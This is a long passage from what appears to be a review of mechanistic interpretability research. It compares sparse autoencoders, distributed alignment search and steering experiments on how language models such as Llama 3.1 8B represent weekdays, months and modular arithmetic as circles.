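Even when the family latents fire, they may not be enough to identify which member is present. In the best of these SAEs, a linear classifier identified the member 69 percent of the time using up to six latents per family, and 87 percent of the time using up to 24. The test included only latents that were active on at least half of a family's examples, which excludes a latent that fires only for Tuesday. The result therefore shows that the general latents contain limited information about individual members, but the whole SAE may contain more.

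A label can also be accurate in one text and wrong in another. One context-binding pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of steered continuations unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. A related problem, described in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), is that a label based on a latent's strongest contexts may describe when the latent is active but not what changing it does.

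### Does the SAE preserve the shape?

Bhalla and colleagues also defend SAEs against some of this criticism. They argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and that the problem is only that the latents don't organise that geometry usefully.

In a code with one latent per day, the decoder directions contain the geometry. The latent activations for any two different days are √2 apart. After decoding, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and the most distant days are 1.95 apart, as on the original circle.

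Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied dense latents, compared activations before and after sparse encoding in three language models in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*. They clustered the activations, aligned the cluster centres from before and after encoding as closely as possible, and measured the remaining mismatch, which is zero when the shapes are identical. The mismatch was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays and 0.40 to 0.61 for months, so encoding seems to rearrange the months more than the weekdays. These numbers are rough because the researchers first compressed the data with a method that can distort distances.

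Bhalla and colleagues' plots for weekdays and colours fit the idea that the decoder preserves a variable's shape. They used labels to choose the top three latents for each variable, then projected the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by those latents' decoder directions. The projections showed the variable's shape more faithfully than plots of the latents' own activations. A few decoder directions can therefore nearly span the variable's subspace even when the SAE uses different latents for different values.

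An SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still reconstruct some variables badly. Weekdays, for example, account for very little of the variance in ordinary text, so an SAE could explain 85 percent of the total variance and still reconstruct them badly. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic data, the 16-dimensional features did lose more than half of their variance when fewer latents could be active.

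## Can a subspace learned from labels hold the whole variable?

SAE training uses no labels, so nothing in the loss rewards keeping the days of the week together. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead starts from a variable that the researcher chooses. It uses labelled examples to learn a subspace in which swapping activations changes the model's output as changing that variable should.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS and illustrates it with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both inputs are 1. The network has two hidden units, and its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs.

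If the base is (0, 1) and we replace its first input with the one from (1, 1), the answer should change to "true". Swapping the first hidden unit isn't enough, because that unit carries only part of the first input. But if we rotate the hidden units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate equals the first input, and swapping it gives "true". DAS finds such rotations by gradient descent.

### How distributed alignment search works

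Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used DAS in *Arithmetic in the Wild* to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is two days after Friday?". The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down a causal model, which is a small program for the task. For weekdays, the simplest one has three variables: the day in the question, the offset (the number of days to add) and the answer. It predicts what the output should be if one of these changes.
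2. Sample pairs of prompts, each with a base and a source. Feucht and colleagues used 4,096 pairs per task, all from prompts that the model answers correctly, and set aside 512 of them for testing.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k. Let R be a matrix with k perpendicular columns of length one. Run the model on both prompts and make the same partial swap as before, now with RRᵀ as the projection P. The base activation h becomes h + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh), where h_c is the source activation.
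4. Compare the model's output with the causal model's prediction. The loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the predicted token a high probability. Adjust R to lower the loss and leave the model's own weights alone.
5. On the test pairs, compute the IIA, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

Suppose the base asks for the day two days after Friday, which is Sunday, and the source asks for the day one day after Tuesday, which is Wednesday. The prediction depends on which variable the subspace is supposed to hold:

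| Variable swapped | What the model should now compute | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Two days after Tuesday | Thursday |
| Offset | One day after Friday | Saturday |
| Answer | The source's own answer | Wednesday |

This pair distinguishes all three variables, but not every pair does. If the base were "five days after Thursday" and the source "two days after Monday", swapping the day and swapping the offset would both give Saturday. Training on thousands of pairs resolves these ambiguities.

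In the idealised weekday plane, DAS could succeed with k = 2 by making u and v the columns of R. Friday's coordinates are (−0.90, −0.43) and Tuesday's are (0.62, 0.78), so the swap adds about 1.5 along u and 1.2 along v, which lands exactly on Tuesday. With k = 1 and u as the only column, the swap leaves Friday's v coordinate in place and gives (0.62, −0.43). That point is closest to Sunday, so the model would answer "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday".

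Other single directions have the same problem. Swapping the component along one direction gives exactly the source day only if that direction is parallel to the line joining the two days. If the seven days form a regular heptagon, this is true for at most 6 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days.

### What success with eight dimensions means

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS at the last token of the prompt in every layer, both after attention and after the MLP, which processes each token separately. The offset reaches the last token around layer 15. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the day and the offset separately. After that MLP, accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 points, and they could swap the answer instead.

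These are the test accuracies at layer 18, before the MLP for the two inputs and after it for the answer:

| Task | Day, month, hour or first number | Offset or second number | Answer | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 8 |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 8 |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 16 (offset: 14) |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 16 (second number: 15) |

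Swapping the whole activation could not separate the day from the offset here. The offset reaches the last token before the day does, so a full swap that moves the day also moves the offset. The learned subspaces are useful because they can separate the two.

Feucht and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 8 for weekdays and months, and the largest was usually the best. The 8 for weekdays is therefore the limit of the search, not a measure of how many dimensions weekdays need. For hours and addition, they extended the range to 16 because accuracy with up to eight dimensions fell short of 90 percent.

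An eight-dimensional subspace is also large enough to hold the weekdays in any arrangement, whether they form a circle, lie along a line or are all equally far apart. A swap depends only on the difference between two activations, so whatever all seven days share cancels out. If we average the activations for each day and subtract the overall mean, the seven vectors add up to zero. Any six of them determine the seventh, so they span at most six dimensions.

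The averages for the 12 months can span 11 dimensions and those for the 24 hours can span 23, so subspaces of 8 and 16 dimensions might not contain them completely. Success with these subspaces is a little more informative, but it still isn't evidence of a circle, because the months can have distinct positions even on a line.

In the weekday results, DAS can swap the answer with 98.3 percent accuracy right after the MLP in layer 18, even though probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. This fits the base-10 addition described earlier.

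A better measure would be the smallest k at which accuracy levels off. If two dimensions worked as well as eight for weekdays, the part of the activation that matters would be a plane. We would still have to plot the averages in that plane to see whether the days form a circle. Setting k to the full width of the activation is uninformative, because the swap then replaces everything and can't isolate the day from the offset.

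*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace as well as its orientation, so researchers don't have to search through values of k by hand. The method learns a mask along with the rotation. The mask gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that dimension comes from the source.

Even perfect accuracy doesn't mean the subspace holds only the named variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace with 100 percent IIA for the binary variable of whether the first word entails the second (as "dog" entails "mammal"). But this subspace could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored the words needed to work out the relation rather than the relation itself.

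### How DAS compares with sparse latents

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared DAS with principal components, neurons (here, the raw coordinates of the activation), and latents from public SAEs. DAS uses labels to learn the directions themselves, while for the alternatives they used labels only to train a mask that selects which units to swap.

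The variables come from three kinds of task. In addition problems, the variable is whether to carry a one. In multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter, which the benchmark separates by shuffling the letters. In questions about cities, they are the continent, country and language. These are the IIA scores for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, in percent:

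| Variable | Possible values | DAS | SAE latents | Principal components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 2 | 65 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| Answer position, questions about colours | 4, ordered | 91 | 65 | 74 | 73 |
| Answer position, science questions | 4, ordered | 84 | 67 | 83 | 82 |
| Answer letter, questions about colours | Many | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Answer letter, science questions | Many | 99 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
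| Continent | Several, unordered | 83 | 72 | 74 | 80 |
| Country | Many, unordered | 64 | 57 | 54 | 59 |
| Language | Many, unordered | 70 | 57 | 57 | 64 |

DAS scored higher than SAE latents on all eight variables, and its average over layers was the best of the four methods on each one. SAE latents did no better than neurons on any variable. The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B, except that SAE latents slightly outscored neurons on three variables, and DAS did worse than the other three methods on the carry.

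The scores don't support attributing DAS's advantage over SAE latents to variables that need several dimensions. The carry is binary, so it has only two averages, which differ along a single direction, and a larger subspace should add nothing. Yet DAS beat SAE latents by 10 points on the carry, compared with 7 points on countries. Its biggest lead, 26 points, was on the position of the answer, which has four ordered values and might fit on a line.

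The carry is an awkward test, however, because no method located it well. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Two other binary variables track the position and the identity of the repeated name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Here the score is a squared error, so lower is better. For position, DAS scored 2.20 and neurons 2.22. For identity, DAS had a clear advantage, scoring 2.08 against 2.35 for neurons, again without needing more than one dimension.

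The answer letters are uninformative for a different reason. Swapping the entire activation at the best layer also scored 100, so DAS could not do better. The city questions are harder because half of the prompts ask about a different attribute from the one being swapped. For example, changing a city's language should leave its continent unchanged. Swapping the entire activation scored only 53 to 62 on these questions.

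DAS leaves room for improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark, in which one team entered two extensions of DAS. The first passed the features through a small neural network during training, and the second only through the tanh function, which maps each value to between −1 and 1.

The simpler version raised the best scores in Llama from 83 to 89 for continent, from 64 to 79 for country and from 70 to 79 for language. The score for the carry stayed at 65. The more flexible version did about as well on the cities and raised the score for the answer position in the colour questions from 91 to 94.

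These gains don't establish that the city variables are non-linear. The small network was active only during training, so it may only have helped gradient descent find a better subspace. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

### Labels or subspaces?

DAS differs from the SAE baseline in that it learns its directions from labels and its unit is a subspace. The benchmark mostly measures the effect of learning directions from labels, because a mask can also change several dimensions together by selecting many latents, principal components or neurons at once.

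For the same reason, a fragmented variable can still get a high score. Suppose an SAE has one latent per weekday and the mask selects all seven. Replacing Friday with Tuesday turns the Friday latent off and the Tuesday latent on, as it should. The SAE would score 100 percent, even though it splits the week into a separate latent for each day.

The difference appears only if we limit how many numbers the swap may change. If it may change two, a subspace that matches the weekday plane works for all 42 ordered pairs of different days. Two weekday latents, such as those for Tuesday and Friday, work only for the two swaps between those days. A fair comparison therefore has to report accuracy for each number of dimensions or latents swapped.

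To separate the two factors, one would also have to vary them independently:

| | Labels only select the units | Labels also train the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | SAE latents with a mask | DAS with k = 1 |
| Subspaces | Subspaces learned without labels, with a mask | DAS with larger k |

Comparing the two columns in the bottom row would isolate how much training directions with labels helps. Comparing the two rows in the left column, with the same limit on dimensions, would isolate how much using subspaces helps. A binary variable could serve as a control, since subspaces shouldn't help there. Weekdays and colours would be natural test cases, but the benchmark includes neither.

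The older benchmark CausalGym gives some idea of how much labels can contribute. It scores methods on 29 grammar tasks by how far their swaps shift the model's output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) calculate in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. But CausalGym also trains each method on control tasks with arbitrary labels. When those control scores are subtracted, DAS beats the whole-activation swap on the median task in only two of nine model sizes, both very small. Much of its apparent lead may therefore come from being trained to shift the output.

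### Can the fitted subspace be an illusion?

DAS searches for a subspace where interventions change the output, but the model may not normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation differs between the base and source prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call this a disconnected direction. The second coordinate can change the output but is the same for both prompts, which makes it dormant. If the activation is (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source, replacing both base coordinates with the source values gives (1, 0) and does not change the output.

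If we now swap only along the diagonal, halfway between the two directions, the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5), because the source has a coordinate of 0.71 on the diagonal and the base has 0. The second coordinate becomes 0.5, a value it had in neither prompt, and the output changes. The swap has turned a difference that didn't affect the output into one that does. The same can happen with subspaces of any size.

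Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The direction seemed to encode the position of a name, though earlier work had found that the layer contributes very little to the task. Such directions are especially likely in MLP layers because many directions in the hidden units don't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less risky, and they found a direction there for the same variable that passed further tests.

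Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

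Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a way to measure the problem without deciding what counts as an illusion. They compare the effect of swapping only the learned subspace with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

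DAS often finds parts of an activation that have a larger effect than the whole, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows. In one sentiment task, a single direction that DAS learned just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

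Their results inside the network are more worrying for anyone using DAS to locate a variable. Across six small models, they found 4,630 combinations of task, layer and position where swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect. DAS directions had a significantly larger effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input. Even so, a non-zero effect from DAS is weak evidence that the model uses a variable at that location.

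Swapping a direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, but this doesn't prove that the direction is illusory. On the task with Mary and John, Tanyel and Ayvaz note that swapping the suspicious MLP direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while swapping the whole MLP changed it by 8 percent. But the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than its whole activation, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent.

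The weekday subspaces look more secure than these examples. They lie in the residual stream, their accuracy is close to 100 percent on unseen pairs, and DAS works less well in some places, as the 80-point fall for months within a single layer shows. An eight-dimensional subspace could still contain some dormant directions. A further check would use pairs of prompts with the same offset, so that swapping the whole activation changes only the day. The effect of that swap could then be compared with the effect of swapping the subspace alone.

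*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states that DAS assumes an invertible map can divide an activation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable, plus a remainder that has no effect on behavior. Standard DAS uses a rotation as the map, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm by some map, if the map need not be linear. High accuracy is then not evidence of how the network works. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for better accuracy.

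One reply is that the restriction to linear subspaces has not been a serious limitation so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. The circles and other curves discussed here also fit the restriction, because each lies in a flat subspace that a rotation can isolate. But a linear map can still produce inflated effects, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found with single directions, so its results must also be checked against the whole activation.

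## Does the model use these shapes, and do the points between values mean anything?

An eight-dimensional DAS subspace can hold the weekdays in any arrangement, so a successful swap doesn't show that the model uses a circle. Engels and colleagues tested the circle specifically. They calculated where a day should lie on it, wrote that point into the activation and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

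### Writing a day onto the circle

Their weekday prompts end in phrases such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven days and offsets of one to seven make 49 prompts, and the equivalent for months makes 144. The models differed widely in how many they answered correctly:

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

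Guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

The intervention changes the activation at the token that names the day:

1. Reduce the activations at that token to their top five principal components. Fit a linear probe Q that maps each one as closely as possible to its day's place on a unit circle, c(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).
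2. Replace the activation with x̄, its average over all prompts. This erases the original day, along with anything else at that token that varies between prompts.
3. Add the smallest change that moves the probe's output to the target day:

x_new = x̄ + Q⁺(c(target) − Qx̄)

Here Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, which converts the two circle coordinates back into an activation.

Unlike a DAS swap, this intervention uses no activation from a prompt about the target day, and the only information about the day at that token is a pair of calculated numbers. Engels and colleagues measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the target answer, so a more negative difference means a stronger effect. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, the intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the target day, especially for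 weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, but the comparison was biased in the circle's favour. The five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the original day, while the circular intervention averaged those traces out.

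The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral to find out which part of the plane matters. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. That supports treating the plane as one variable, but it doesn't show that an angle partway between two days means anything, because the top answer is always one of the seven days.

Engels and colleagues also tested the plane they had recovered by clustering SAE latents. At layer 8 of Mistral, a circular probe fitted within this plane gave an average score difference of −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied the same two probes at layer 6, the SAE-based probe still worked, with a difference of −2.32, but the ordinary one gave 0.029. One would expect a value near zero if the intervention erased the original day and put nothing usable in its place.

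The ordinary probe probably fitted details specific to layer 8 and the 49 prompts, while the SAE had learned from over a billion tokens of varied text. The SAE splits the week among many latents, but together they can identify a plane that the model uses. That plane carries over between layers better than one fitted directly to the task.

### Adding months in base 10

These interventions show that the model reads the day from the circle, but they don't show how it adds the offset. It may do so by rotation. If month m lies at 30m degrees, August is at 240°, and adding six months is a half turn, to February at 60°. Engels and colleagues suspected an algorithm of this kind. In layer 25 of Mistral, they removed the part of the activations that a regression could predict from the input day and the offset separately, and the answers formed a clear circle in what remained.

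Small networks trained only on modular addition do compute with circles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 2 = 1. The networks place each number on several circles. In most of the architectures, the first layer adds the two numbers' points as vectors:

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

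The result lies on a line at the average of the two angles, from which later layers can recover the sum. The results for all pairs of inputs fill a disc. An architecture that received the two inputs separately formed a torus instead, with one circle for each input. In both cases, wrapping around takes no extra step, because 59 and 0 are the same point on every circle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B instead answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

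With offsets of up to two years, the model answered every month question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55 percent of the others. For hours, the figures were 100 and 61 percent. This is a first clue that the model doesn't simply rotate around a circle, because rotating from December to January would be no harder than from June to July. Larger sums also tend to involve larger offsets, which might explain some of the errors, but even when the offset was no more than one cycle, most errors were on questions that wrapped around.

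Patching between tasks gives better evidence. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces that DAS had found for ordinary addition and for a calendar task, then swapped activations within the combined subspace. Patching from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February". At layer 18, these swaps worked at least 40 percent of the time for weekdays, months and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

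In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. For months, the model produced the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Calendar sums are always small, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit when it computes them. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March, so the patch must have carried more than a position on a 12-month circle.

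The model can have the right sum and still give the wrong answer. The swap revealed the correct sum for 63 percent of the month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. In those cases, the error comes from converting the sum to a month.

### Circles for numbers

The sum itself lies on circles, though their periods suit base-10 numbers rather than calendars. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum at each period from 1 to 150. They found clear signals at 2, 5, 10 and 20, and strong but more diffuse ones at longer periods, including 50 and 100. These are much like the circles in the number helix. The angles for August plus six months show the difference between the two methods:

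| Circle | August, or 8 | Six | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 240° | 180° | 60°, February |
| Period 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° |
| Period 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° |
| Period 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |

As in the helix, the short periods can't tell 14 from 4 or 24 (April and December), so the model also needs slower circles.

The probes also worked on calendar questions. When the researchers changed an activation's angles to match a different sum, the model's answer tended to change to the corresponding month, weekday or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The rest of the activation must therefore affect the answer too.

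Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2 percent of the neurons there. The researchers chose them because their output directions overlap strongly with the DAS subspace for sums. They then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. These are the resulting accuracies, with calendar offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
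|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and writes to the circle with the same period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting only those two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the opposite parity.

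Weekdays fit this account less well. Patching from weekday questions into addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. Steering with the probes worked best when Saturday was counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering and say they don't understand how the model numbers them. They are more confident that the model uses the addition neurons, since removing those neurons more than halves its accuracy on weekdays.

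### How the two findings fit together

The circular interventions and the base-10 sums concern different stages of the calculation. In early layers, the model represents the day or month as a position on a circle, at the token that names it. The model then copies this information to the last token and adds the numbers there in layer 18, a few layers before probes can reliably find a circle for the answer.

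Writing a new day onto the early circle changes one of the inputs to the addition, so it changes the answer whatever method the model uses to add. The late circle that Engels and colleagues found in Mistral also fits this sequence. Engels and colleagues' suggestion that the model rotates around the calendar circle doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B. It might still hold for Mistral or the older Llama 3 8B, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. Feucht and colleagues also don't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

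In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months represents the input and later the answer, but the model does the addition with circles that represent numbers. A language model can therefore compute with angles without using the ones in a plot of its inputs.

### Steering along the curve

Chris Olah proposed testing whether the week is really a multidimensional variable by checking whether the positions between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does, and "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday. The researchers took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

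In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an activation moves through those positions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B calendar questions, averaged its layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs, using the probabilities of the seven days and of everything else combined. To measure the distance between two outputs, they took the square root of each probability, calculated the straight-line distance between the results and divided it by √2. The outputs form a circle because most of the probability that isn't on the model's top answer goes to neighbouring days. If the model were always certain, every pair of days would be at distance 1, so the outputs wouldn't form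 a circle.

The researchers then steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes tokens that aren't days became more likely than any single day.

The idealised week suggests why. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22 percent as far from the centre of the circle as the days are, so it is far from every day.

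Wurgaft and colleagues repeated this with months, letters and ages. The correlations below compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, so lower is better:

| Variable | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, steering along the curve | Deviation, steering in a straight line |
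|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about this work by the interpretability company Goodfire, the researchers call the match striking because the two shapes did not have to align.

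The method also works in two dimensions. When a language model reads a long random walk between words arranged on a 5-by-5 grid, its activations come to represent the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to these activations and could move the model's predictions along one axis of the grid with little effect on the other.

These results are a good argument for steering along the curve but weaker evidence that the points between days mean something. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the days should appear in order. The output curve is also an interpolation between seven averages, so an output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday could lie on it even if the model never produces such an output without intervention.

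### Seven spokes

*Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested continuity directly and concluded that the week looks more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring. Most of its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers began with sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted a closed curve through the activations for the seven days at layer 2, moved the activation along it in equal steps and measured the output at the end of the sentence. The output changed little near each day's activation and quickly between days.

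They then measured sensitivity, how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. Sensitivity around the weekday curve had seven minima, one at each day. The low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve, like the spokes of a wheel.

This pattern is much stronger for changes along the curve than in other directions. The table shows sensitivity between days divided by sensitivity at the days, measured on the curve:

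| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the curve | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Gupta and colleagues removed the day names from the output and measured again, to test whether the seven minima only reflected the model switching between seven possible words. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks between days remained. They caution that nobody fully understands why regions of low sensitivity exist, so a minimum doesn't prove that the model treats a point as a distinct state.

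In their other tests, they looked for something that might fall in the gaps. If the circle represented continuous time and each day's name sat at noon, 11 pm should move an activation about 24° towards the next day. In prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}.", clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The shifts went in the right direction, as they had for Engels and colleagues, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

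Position on the curve also had almost no effect on the model's estimate of the time. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted. Steering the day halfway to its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change along a direction outside the curve, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. So the model encodes time of day in a form that steering can change, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

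The points between days might also represent uncertainty about which of two days is meant. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved towards the centre along the line from the centre to one day, instead of around the curve towards the other day. For pairs two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were too close together to separate clearly.

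Finally, the researchers looked at ordinary web text. They fitted the weekday plane to about a third of their excerpts and examined the other 32,799, each ending in the name of a day. They replaced that name with each of the seven days in turn and found that an excerpt's context shifted the activations for all seven together. This shift scattered the activations widely, so many appeared to lie between days. Subtracting it left seven distinct clusters and reduced the typical scatter within a day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

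Every excerpt in this search ended in a day name, so the search could find only day names in new positions. It could not have found the "weekend" tokens that Engels and colleagues saw between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. But those tokens don't require a continuous circle. "Weekend" refers to both days, so the model could represent it as the average of the Saturday and Sunday vectors, which points exactly between them at 90 percent of the normal length. In a noisy plot, that average would be hard to tell from a point on the circle.

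### Why early and late layers give different answers

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues found steps, but they steered at different stages. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the calendar questions Wurgaft and colleagues used, and got both results from the same model. Steering the day name at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth change.

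At layer 28, only a few layers remain before the output, so moving the activation from Monday towards Tuesday raises the score for "Tuesday" and lowers the score for "Monday" fairly directly. Probability therefore shifts gradually from one to the other. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can suppress small deviations from a day and amplify larger ones. The steps do become sharper when more layers separate the steering layer from the measured layer.

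The two experiments differ in both layer and target. One steered the day in the question at layer 2, and the other steered the answer at layer 28. It's hard to vary only the layer, because the information moves between tokens from layer to layer. On the calendar questions, steering the day name gave the right answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22. Steering the last token had no effect until layer 18, then worked increasingly often, reaching 83 percent by layer 31.

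The positions between days might therefore mean different things at the two stages. Late in the model, a position between two days can represent a probability split between two words, which is useful for controlling the output but isn't a time between Monday and Tuesday. For the day in the question, nobody has yet found a position between days that the model uses. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly and that steering intermediate variables remains to be tested.

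### What this means for splitting a variable

If the week has only seven states, an SAE with one latent per day describes its values fairly. Each latent has a fixed direction and a variable strength, as a spoke does. When a sentence makes Monday less certain and the activation moves inwards, the SAE can represent the change with a lower value of the Monday latent. On this evidence, the objection that the weekday circle is just seven one-dimensional features looks stronger than it did from the plots alone.

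Such an SAE still doesn't show the order of the days or the distances between them unless someone compares the decoder directions. How much that matters depends on what the model does next. Adding six months to August requires August's position in the year, 8, which a separate latent for each month could supply. But twelve unrelated latents wouldn't explain why the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring months. Representing seven days also doesn't require twenty overlapping latents, so it doesn't justify dilution.

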